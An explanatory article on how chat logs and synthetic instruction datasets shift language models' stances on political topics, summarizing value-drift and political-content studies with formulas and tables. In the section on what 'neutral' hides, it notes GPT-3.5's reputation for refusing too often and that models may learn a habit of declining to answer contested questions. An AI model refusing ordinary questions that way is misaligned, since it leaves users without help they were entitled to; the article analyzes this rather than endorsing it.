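# What language models learn about values from real chat logs and from synthetic instruction data

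## What chat logs and synthetic instruction sets contain

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further on example conversations. Some of those examples are chat logs, which are records of real people talking to a chatbot already in use. Others are synthetic instruction data, in which a model wrote both the request and the answer.

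Developers mostly use such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that developers don't usually aim to instill particular ethical values. The datasets still contain opinions. An answer to a question about immigration policy, for example, either favors one side or is deliberately neutral. A model trained on thousands of such answers tends to adopt their leanings, so it matters who wrote them.

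### From base model to chatbot

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to the original GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at an appropriate point.

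Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with suitable replies and trains the model to reproduce the replies. Developers mostly use chat logs and synthetic instruction data at this stage.

After SFT comes preference optimization. Each example now has one prompt and two replies, one of which a person or another model has marked as better, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Three methods recur in the research on values:

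- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer. It then adjusts the language model to score well, with a penalty for straying far from where it started.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves, though it still measures the new model against the starting one.
- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops that comparison too. It pushes the preferred reply ahead of the rejected one by a set margin, after correcting for length.

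### Whose words the model imitates

SFT minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ and replies $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the reply when it has the prompt in front of it. Lowering the loss means raising that probability. A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm breaks up into a sum over the tokens of the reply:

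$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as input, so no term in the sum trains the model to predict it. Suppose a user angrily writes that all tax is theft, and the chatbot answers with a calm survey of the arguments. Training on that exchange makes the model more likely to answer an angry message with a calm survey, but does not directly train it to write angry messages about tax.

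Real conversations go back and forth, so in practice the training program reads the whole transcript as one string of tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and applies a mask:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

with $m_t = 1$ on the chatbot's tokens and $m_t = 0$ on the user's. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent when they set the "prompt loss weight" to 0. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of an early open chatbot by a group of university researchers, describes the same choice for longer conversations: the loss covers only the chatbot's output. There are exceptions. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained a model called WildLlama to predict the users' messages as well as the replies.

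A model trained on a log of human conversations usually learns to produce only the chatbot's replies. Users shape those replies by choosing the subjects, framing the questions and pushing back, but another model wrote the replies themselves. Any difference between a chat log and a synthetic dataset may therefore be due more to the replies than to the presence of real users.

### Three collections of logs

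WildChat is a dataset of conversations with two chatbots that Ai2 put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. In return for free access, visitors agreed to let the researchers anonymously collect their transcripts and the technical headers their browsers sent. The first large release held a million conversations and more than 2.5 million turns.

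Collection continued, and the extended version started from 4,804,190 conversations. The dataset card *WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists the 4,743,336 that remained after the removal of those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as sexual content involving minors. These include 122,921 conversations with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. Another card, *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, covers the version that most researchers are meant to use. That version has 3,199,860 conversations, because it also excludes 1,543,476 that either OpenAI's tool or a second detector, Detoxify, had marked as toxic. The toxicity filter removed about a third of the conversations, so a model trained on the filtered version learns from exchanges that are more polite overall than those on the actual service.

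Some WildChat traffic looks like software using a free chatbot as a back end. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analyzed conversations from March 2023 to July 2025 and found huge spikes in the later months. Many prompts shared identical templates and asked for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. The researchers cut the data off at September 2024 for their main analysis. A model trained on the full release without a similar cut is trained partly on replies to these templated prompts.

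ShareGPT was a website where people could post their ChatGPT conversations. In early 2023, LMSYS gathered about 70,000 of them through the site's public interface to train Vicuna. It converted the web pages back to formatted text, filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality samples, and split long conversations into pieces short enough for the model to process. LMSYS did not plan to release its copy. Every conversation in ShareGPT is there because a user thought it worth sharing, a kind of selection that WildChat does not have.

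The same circle of researchers then ran a free website where anyone could talk to Vicuna and other models without registering. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations collected from the site between April and August 2023. They are in 154 languages and came from 210,479 IP addresses. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. They could talk to one model, choose two to compare side by side, or compare two anonymous models in a "battle". The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations, and the researchers expected the true share of unsafe conversations to be higher because the tool misses a lot of unsafe content.

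LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models, collected from a site where Vicuna was the default. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version accounts for 490,712 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4 and 2,241 for Anthropic's Claude 2. This means roughly half of the replies come from a small model that learned its style from ChatGPT's replies on ShareGPT. Another 62,469 conversations are with Alpaca, which learned from synthetic data. Logs of real chats can therefore contain habits that models learned from synthetic data.

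### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Unlike chat logs, synthetic instruction data is made without users. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of having people write thousands of tasks, so they and their labmates wrote 175, each with an instruction and a worked example, and had GPT-3 write the rest. Their Self-Instruct method repeats four steps.

1. A script draws eight instructions from the pool, six by humans and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
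2. GPT-3 sorts each new instruction, with 31 of the seed tasks as a guide, according to whether it is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes whatever input the task needs, and then the reply. For classification tasks it works backwards, choosing the answer and then writing an input to fit. Without this reversal the inputs bunched around one answer: in a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none.
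4. A filter admits a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity (a score for overlapping word sequences) to every instruction already there is below 0.7. The filter also drops tasks about images, exact duplicates, and replies that merely repeat the input.

This yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 completed examples, with replies averaging 18.9 words. One author checked 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the replies were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples. Most of the faulty replies had the right format or were partly right. GPT-3 still improved greatly when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on this material, and it nearly matched an early OpenAI model trained on human-written demonstrations. A model seems able to learn the form of a reply from supervised fine-tuning even when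 the content is wrong, which matters when the content is an opinion.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reused the 175 seed tasks but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The Stanford team also simplified the pipeline by dropping the sorting step, having the model write 20 instructions at a time, and keeping one example per instruction. They got 52,000 items for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

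The source of the replies affects what values a model can learn from them. Self-Instruct's replies come from a base model that no company had yet taught how to behave, while Alpaca's come from a commercial product, text-davinci-003, so Alpaca could copy whatever OpenAI had taught that model about how to answer people. In one harmless example, Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca gives shorter answers than ChatGPT, which they attributed to text-davinci-003's short outputs. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and covered only one set of tasks, but it shows that a model trained for a few hundred dollars can come close to the one it imitates.

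In April 2023, a WildChat user compiling a guidebook to Morocco asked GPT-4 to explain the trams in a "humanlike style" that did not repeat itself or sound unnatural. The user had a specific project and apparently some experience of chatbot prose. An ordinary Alpaca item has the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy," and the reply is a numbered list of three sentences recommending a balanced diet, regular exercise and enough sleep. The instruction comes from no particular person, so the reply has no individual circumstances to take into account. Neither item touches a disputed question, and Bhatia and colleagues had to search both datasets for items that do.

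### Magpie

Self-Instruct and Alpaca both depend on their seeds. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses none. A chatbot receives each message inside a template, in which one marker opens the user's turn, the message follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's chat model, only the opening marker. The model continues text, and the most likely text after that marker is a user's message, so the model wrote one. When it signaled the end of the message, the researchers put the message into the full template and had the same model reply to it.

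Repeating this produced 4 million instructions with their replies. The dataset made with the 8-billion-parameter model took 206 processor-hours, and the one made with the 70-billion-parameter model took 614. Over half of the tasks in the larger model's dataset are requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. To filter the data, Xu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model grade each instruction for quality and difficulty. They also measured how close each instruction was to its nearest neighbor, to discard repeats, and scored the replies with a reward model. Models therefore wrote the prompts and replies, and supplied most of the grades that users of the dataset use to decide what to keep.

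Models can learn what users say even when the user's text is masked in the loss described above. Xu and colleagues report that their method works even on models trained this way. They suspect that such models retain an implicit memory of the kinds of instruction they saw, but they leave the question open. Pretraining might also explain the result, since the web contains many examples of people asking for things.

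A safety classifier found potentially harmful content in less than 1% of Magpie's synthetic data. By comparison, OpenAI's tool flagged 5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Ai2 filtered out a third of WildChat. These figures come from different detectors and aren't exactly comparable, but the higher rates in real chat logs are unsurprising because many people who find a free, anonymous chatbot will try to make it write something it should not.

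### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the reply

Prompts can also be useful without their original replies. Zheng and colleagues suggested that a researcher who dislikes Vicuna's answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M can keep the prompts and have another model write new answers. They had some evidence that the answers were the weak point. Llama 2 7B scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, after fine-tuning on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and 5.86 after fine-tuning on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets also differed in their prompts and amount of text.

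Hybrid data pairs real users' prompts with newly generated replies from a chosen model. Feuer and Hegde built the largest example in *WildChat-50M*, extending WildChat with replies from more than 50 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

People can write both sides too. Volunteers wrote as both the user and the assistant for OpenAssistant, a 2023 project that Zheng and colleagues list as having 66,497 conversations from 13,500 people in 35 languages. No Robots, which Hugging Face released the same year, has 10,000 prompts and replies written by paid annotators. LongForm, another 2023 dataset, uses the remaining combination, a model's prompt with a human's reply. The replies are documents that people had already written, and a model composed an instruction that each document would answer.

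| | A human wrote the reply | A model wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **A human wrote the prompt** | OpenAssistant, No Robots | Chat logs: WildChat, ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Hybrid data: WildChat-50M |
| **A model wrote the prompt** | LongForm | Synthetic instruction data: Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Magpie |

Nearly all the data is in the right-hand column of the table. Human replies are slow and expensive to collect, so 10,000 of them is a sizable dataset, while Magpie generated millions in a few hundred processor-hours. Open recipes for training chatbots now tend to combine data from several cells of the table. The training data for OLMo 3, which Ai2 released with the model in late 2025, pairs chat prompts from WildChat with replies from newer models and adds many model-written prompts. Recipes like this discard most of WildChat's original GPT-3.5 replies.

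### Stance, value, sycophancy and skew

To say what a model takes from any of these datasets, researchers need something to measure. Bhatia and colleagues start from the stance, the position that a single reply takes on a disputed topic, which they class as support, neutral or oppose. A model's value on a topic is the average of its stances over many questions. In symbols, for a topic $T$ with a set of questions $\mathcal{X}_T$, the share that goes to stance $s$ is

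$$v_\theta(T)_s=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_T|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T}\;\sum_{y}\,p(s\mid x,y,T)\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p(s\mid x,y,T)$ is the probability that reply $y$ to question $x$ takes stance $s$. The inner sum runs over all possible replies and weights each by how likely the model is to write it. Support, neutral and oppose get one number each, and the three add up to one. A model at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on immigration would mostly write replies in favor of it. Value drift is the change in these numbers between two points in training.

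This notion of value covers only what a model writes when asked, not its motives. Averaging also loses information, because a model at (0.5, 0, 0.5) might take a consistent position on each question or answer every question by a coin toss.

The stance is toward the topic, not the user's wording. One example question from Bhatia and colleagues is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A reply that begins with "yes" opposes immigration but agrees with what the question seems to want. A dataset full of supportive stances is therefore not necessarily full of agreement with users.

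Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or yielding to the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Telling a user that a correct sum is correct is therefore not sycophantic. Readers often cannot tell from the reply alone whether it is sycophantic. They also need to know what the user believed or hoped for, and what a good answer would have been.

Demographic skew is the over- or under-representation of groups of people among those whose prompts, situations or views appear in the data. In a chat log, it can begin with who used the chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat has far too many heavy, proficient users to represent the public. Synthetic data has no users, but it can still be skewed, because a model that writes a request for help with a wedding speech or a rent dispute also has to invent, at least in outline, the person asking.

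## How fine-tuning copies the stances in its data

Researchers can test how a dataset affects a model's opinions by training copies of one base model on different datasets and asking every copy the same questions. Bhatia and colleagues did this with WildChat and Alpaca. They used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on each dataset, which produced eight fine-tuned models.

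The researchers used 255,751 conversations for the WildChat training runs, all in English, and 46,801 examples for the Alpaca runs. Each run went through its dataset three times in batches of 128, which took roughly 6,000 updates for WildChat and 1,100 for Alpaca. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that point) every 500 updates for WildChat and every 100 for Alpaca, and tested every checkpoint.

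### The questions and the judge

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote on value-related subjects. Some of the prompts were statements, so Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turn them into questions. For example, one person's statement that abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances became a question about whether the chatbot thinks so. A clustering program then sorted the questions into 22 groups by meaning, and the researchers kept 11 groups on which people's values clearly differ. GPT-4o removed questions that did not involve values or had only one reasonable answer. The researchers then randomly selected 50 questions from each group, for a total of 550.

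Each checkpoint answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then read the question, the reply and the name of the topic, and classed the reply as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers recorded how probable GPT-4o found each option as well as which one it picked. If $\ell_s$ is the log-probability of option $s$, the reply's score for that stance is

$$p(s\mid x,y,T)=\frac{e^{\ell_s}}{e^{\ell_{\text{support}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{neutral}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{oppose}}}}$$

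A reply that leans gently towards immigration might therefore count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. The definition of a model's value averages over every reply the model could write, which nobody can compute. With five sampled replies $y_1,\dots,y_5$ to each of the 50 questions, the estimate is

$$v_\theta(T)_s\approx\frac{1}{50}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p(s\mid x,y_i,T)$$

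Bhatia and colleagues describe training with two further numbers. Drift magnitude is the value drift for a single stance between two checkpoints $t$ and $t'$, here the base model and the end of SFT:

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s-v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time measures how quickly the change came. Over the course of training, each stance's share reaches a highest or lowest point. If $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number of updates it takes to get within the 95% confidence interval of that point, and $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the length of the run, then

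$$\eta_s(t,t')=\frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose the topic is school uniforms, with two questions and two replies to each, and GPT-4o scores the base model's replies like this:

| Invented scores | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first reply | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Question 1, second reply | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
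| Question 2, first reply | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Question 2, second reply | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Value (average)** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

After 1,000 updates, the model's value is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The drift magnitudes are −0.2 for support, +0.5 for neutral and −0.3 for oppose, which add up to zero because the three shares always total one. Suppose the neutral share was 0.68 after 100 updates and peaked at 0.73 after 300, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.79. The neutral share was already inside that interval by update 100, so the drift time is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

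### What the eight models learned

Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's replies on immigration by 0.38, while opposition fell by 0.26 and support by 0.12. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and moved 0.15 from opposition to support.

Qwen3-4B's replies to the question of whether to "close the gates and stop immigration" illustrate these numbers. The base model's reply was no, followed by a list of the benefits of immigration. The reply from the version fine-tuned on WildChat began with a statement that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions, and then summarized the arguments of both sides. The reply from the Alpaca version was a few sentences rejecting the idea, including "Immigration brings diversity and enriches our culture."

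The drift time for neutrality in the WildChat run was 0.09, so the change was essentially complete after 9% of training. It may have come sooner, because 0.09 corresponds to the first saved checkpoint and is the lowest drift time in the SFT results. By that checkpoint, the model had seen about 64,000 conversations, a quarter of its first pass through the data.

Results for all 11 topics appear below for Llama-3-3B and for Qwen3-8B, the model that moved least on average.

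| Topic, as named to the judge | WildChat: change in neutral, Llama-3-3B | WildChat: change in neutral, Qwen3-8B | Alpaca: change in support, Llama-3-3B | Alpaca: change in support, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | +0.66 | +0.61 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Elections and politics | +0.59 | +0.47 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | +0.33 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
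| Religion and spirituality beliefs | +0.46 | +0.33 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | +0.31 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Family and relationship values | +0.29 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Work-life balance and fair labor rights | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Racism | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.06 |

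The WildChat result is very strong. Neutrality rose on every topic in all four models, by an average of 0.30 to 0.41 depending on the model. The Alpaca result is much weaker. Support rose in 33 of the 44 combinations of model and topic and fell in eight, and the average rise was 0.08 in the two Llama models, 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and only 0.03 in Qwen3-8B. Even the immigration result depends on the model, since Alpaca raised Qwen3-4B's support by only 0.01. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values early and strongly. The WildChat results support this conclusion, but several of the Alpaca models ended up close to where they began.

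Alpaca's smaller size probably doesn't explain the gap. The WildChat models had shifted within 500 updates, and the Alpaca runs lasted more than twice that long. It seems more likely that the base models' answers already resembled Alpaca's. If two thirds of a base model's replies support immigration, training it on a dataset with the same proportion will change very little.

The WildChat models shifted most toward neutrality on abortion, economic policy and elections, where the major parties in many countries disagree, and least on racism and labor rights. Asked whether schools may teach children about gender identities, the WildChat version of Llama-3-8B disclaimed any opinion and then argued that they should. The model seems to have learned both the disclaimer and which subjects to actually treat neutrally. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many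 of WildChat's replies.

Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the models in other ways. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-3B scored 56% before fine-tuning, 54% after training on WildChat and 52% after training on Alpaca.

The Llama-3-8B results are a little less trustworthy than the rest. The model's published drift times match those of Llama-3-3B in every entry, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Its three changes for abortion under WildChat should sum to zero but sum to −0.04, a gap too large to be rounding. These look like copying errors, and the other three models support the main finding without Llama-3-8B.

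### What "neutral" and "support" hide

Under the judge's instructions, a reply is neutral if it takes neither side or "avoids expressing a stance". A refusal to discuss abortion and a careful account of both positions therefore get the same label, although only the second would help a user who wanted to understand the debate. Refusals may well be common in WildChat, since Bhatia and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as known for refusing too often as well as for neutral replies. Some of the models' measured neutrality may therefore be a learned habit of declining to answer. The limit of 256 tokens could also raise the count of neutral replies, since it might cut off a long reply before its conclusion.

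The meaning of "support" also depends on how the researchers named the topic, most clearly in the case of racism. Training on Alpaca, a bland set of household tips and writing exercises, raised "support" on this topic by 0.13 in three of the four models and by 0.06 in the fourth. GPT-4o probably counted many replies that condemn racism, or affirm that it exists, as supportive, so the increase is unlikely to mean that the models became more racist. The racism row of the table is best ignored for this reason.

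Support is the progressive position on six of the other topics, including abortion, immigration and climate action. A rise in support on these topics could mean that a model has become more progressive, or more inclined to approve of any topic. The death penalty helps to distinguish between these explanations because support for it is usually a conservative position. Alpaca lowered support for the death penalty in all four models, though by no more than 0.08, which is mild evidence against indiscriminate approval. The evidence for a progressive shift isn't strong either, since support for progressive economic policies rose by 0.06 at most and fell in Qwen3-8B.

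The wording of the questions matters too. If a model answered yes to everything, its measured value on a topic would depend on how many of the 50 questions leaned each way. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether wording changes a model's stance, using 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from controversies described on Wikipedia. The two prompts in each pair invite opposite stances on the same issue, and a judge model checks whether the replies hold to one position or both stay neutral. Leading models differed considerably in how often their replies passed this check.

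Bhatia and colleagues put the same 550 questions to every checkpoint, so a lopsided set of questions could not by itself explain why the WildChat and Alpaca models differ, but it could if one dataset made models more suggestible than the other. Paired questions like those in *VAL-Bench* would show whether that happened, and whether Alpaca's "support" is support for a cause or agreement with the person asking.

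Base models often ignore questions, so the researchers added the word "Response:" to the prompts for base models only. Some of the measured drift from base model to fine-tuned model may come from this change of format. The comparison between datasets is not affected, because the WildChat and Alpaca versions share the same base model and received the same prompts. On immigration, the two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-3B differed by 0.37 in neutrality.

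GPT-4o seems reliable as the judge. Its labels matched a manual check of 100 replies, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label 93% of the time on 25,000 replies. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and neither check necessarily shows what "support" means on a topic called "racism".

### Did the models copy the data?

So far the experiment shows that the choice of dataset changed the models' stances. To show that the models copied the stances in their data, Bhatia and colleagues also had to estimate the stances in WildChat and Alpaca. Most items in either dataset have nothing to do with politics, so the researchers searched for the ones that do. They converted every item and all 550 test questions into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together). They kept each item whose cosine similarity to at least one question was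 0.5 or higher, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They then used GPT-4o to classify the stance of each item they kept.

About 72.3% of the sampled WildChat items were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive. These proportions fit the direction each dataset moved the models. The fit is quite close on abortion, where fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share by 0.73, to at least 0.73, which is near the average for the data.

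This estimate is the weakest part of the study, especially for Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues don't report how many Alpaca items passed the similarity threshold. The number may be small, since the dataset has only 52,000 items and many are about everyday matters, and 67% of 60 items would be much weaker evidence than 67% of 3,000. The search also favors texts that resemble the test questions, so it may miss opinions expressed in passing, such as in short stories where the landlord is always the villain.

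GPT-4o also judged the whole conversation, including the user's part, although SFT normally trains the model only on the reply. If a prompt asks for three benefits of wind power and the reply lists three, the label would be "support" for climate action. The model might learn a favorable view of wind power from this item, or it might learn only to list benefits when asked. A dataset could therefore be full of one-sided answers, because the prompts call for them, without making the model one-sided on open questions.

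This weakens the explanation but not the experimental result, which depends on the trained models' replies and not on any inspection of the datasets. Given the size and consistency of the effect, it is very plausible that the models learned neutrality from WildChat, but it is only a reasonable guess that they learned supportiveness from Alpaca.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of real users from the effect of the replies, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in both, and in size and conversation length.

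### Political content in pretraining and fine-tuning data

Qwen3-4B's responses favored immigration before any fine-tuning, so that leaning must have come from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much political material each stage of training contains, and which way it leans, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Few developers publish their training data, which limited the choice of models. The researchers had data from both pretraining and later stages for OLMo 3. They added Falcon2-11B, trained on a web collection called RefinedWeb, and Pythia-12B, trained on a mixed collection called The Pile. Both models have published pretraining data that does not overlap with OLMo 3's.

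The researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two mid-sized language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. "Neutral" covers everything without a clear political lean, such as a recipe or a balanced article on taxation.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
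|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT mix | OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

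Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by far the most in the SFT mix, where the ratio is 6.28 to 1. The SFT mix has a smaller share of left-leaning documents than OLMo 3's main pretraining data, but its ratio is higher because right-leaning documents are almost absent (523 of 144,927). Over 97% of the mix is neutral in the broad sense, so the ratio describes a small part of what the model sees during SFT.

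The labels are fairly accurate but tend to miss left-leaning texts. On a set of news articles that people had rated, the labeling system identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. Ceron and colleagues also checked three of the pretraining datasets without a classifier, by counting politically slanted documents from known news outlets. Between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets, but 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, which weakens this as evidence of a left lean in the data.

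There was no such check for the SFT mix, and its labels have another weakness because the researchers tested their system on news articles and pretraining documents, which don't look much like a chatbot's replies. One common theme in the SFT mix's political documents has the keywords "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect". Some of these documents may be polite refusals to write something demeaning about a group of people. If so, the same kind of reply could count as left-leaning for Ceron and colleagues and as neutral for Bhatia and colleagues.

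### Comparing the data's stances with the models'

A count of left- and right-leaning documents says nothing about particular policies, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight issues, among them migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. For a dataset, they counted the documents that support a policy, $S$, and those that oppose it, $O$, and computed

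$$\text{stance of the data}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

The stance score runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favor). Published counts for OLMo 2, the previous version of the model, provide an example. In its main pretraining sample, 413 documents supported restrictive migration policy and 588 opposed it, for a score of −0.17. In its SFT sample, 17 supported it and 87 opposed it, for a score of −0.67. The SFT data was much more lopsided, though this is based on only 104 documents.

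For the models, the researchers used 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each statement appeared in six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and each version came with 12 different instructions. With 30 answers to every combination, a model gave 2,160 answers per statement. Its stance on policy $p$ is

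$$\text{stance of the model}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}_p|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_p}a_{p,j}\,r_j$$

where $\mathcal{J}_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, $a_{p,j}$ is 1 or −1 depending on whether agreement with statement $j$ favors the policy, and $r_j$ is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. A model that agrees with everything would agree with both a statement and its opposite, and the two would tend to cancel out. This method therefore deals with the problem of wording better than a fixed list of questions does.

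Each model and each dataset has eight numbers, one per policy. Ceron and colleagues compared them using Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs. For the OLMo 3 base model, it was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After SFT, the model's correlation with the SFT mix was 0.96. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

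### Why the base model limits the blame on SFT

OLMo 3's stances would correlate strongly with the SFT mix even if SFT had no effect on them. The fine-tuned model would simply keep the base model's stances, which already track the pretraining data, and the pretraining data leans in the same direction as the SFT mix on all eight policies. The correlation of 0.96 therefore doesn't prove that OLMo 3 got its politics from the SFT mix.

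A little arithmetic shows how uninformative a high correlation can be here. If $A$ correlates with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, then $A$ and $C$ can't be entirely independent:

$$r_{AC}\;\ge\;r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

Let $A$ be the OLMo 3 base model, $B$ its pretraining data Dolma 3, and $C$ Falcon2's dataset RefinedWeb. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ is 0.92, and Ceron and colleagues report a correlation of 0.956 between $B$ and $C$. By the formula, the correlation between OLMo 3 and RefinedWeb must be at least 0.76, even though OLMo 3 was not trained on RefinedWeb. That is higher than the correlation between Pythia and its own training data.

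The rise from 0.92 to 0.96 is also weak evidence. With only eight policies, the confidence intervals are wide (0.62 to 0.99 for the base model, 0.80 to 0.99 after SFT) and overlap almost completely. OLMo 3's stances keep the same direction from one checkpoint to the next but differ in strength. The SFT mix could well have strengthened the model's existing views, since it is significantly more one-sided than the pooled pretraining data on five of the eight policies. However, base models are bad at following the instruction to agree or disagree, which makes their stances look weak, so a model that had only learned to answer the question would also appear to have firmer opinions. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between data and models as an association and do not claim causation.

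Measuring the effect of SFT requires comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one. Bhatia and colleagues did this and found that the biggest change was in how often a model takes a side at all. There is less evidence that SFT determines which side it takes. Training on Alpaca usually moved models slightly further towards support, with the smallest effect in Qwen3-8B. A cleaner test for political stances would be to train OLMo 3's base model on its SFT mix with and without the 3,812 documents that lean left or right, then compare how often the resulting models disagree with restrictive migration policy.

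## Separating the users' prompts from the model's replies

Training on WildChat made models more neutral than training on Alpaca did, but real users' prompts may explain little of this difference, because the datasets' replies also differ. According to Feuer and Hegde, 76% of the conversations in the million-conversation release of WildChat were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24% with GPT-4, in versions dated from March 2023 to January 2024. All of Alpaca's replies came from the older text-davinci-003. WildChat's conversations often run to several turns and cover whatever users asked about, while Alpaca consists of single exchanges about invented tasks.

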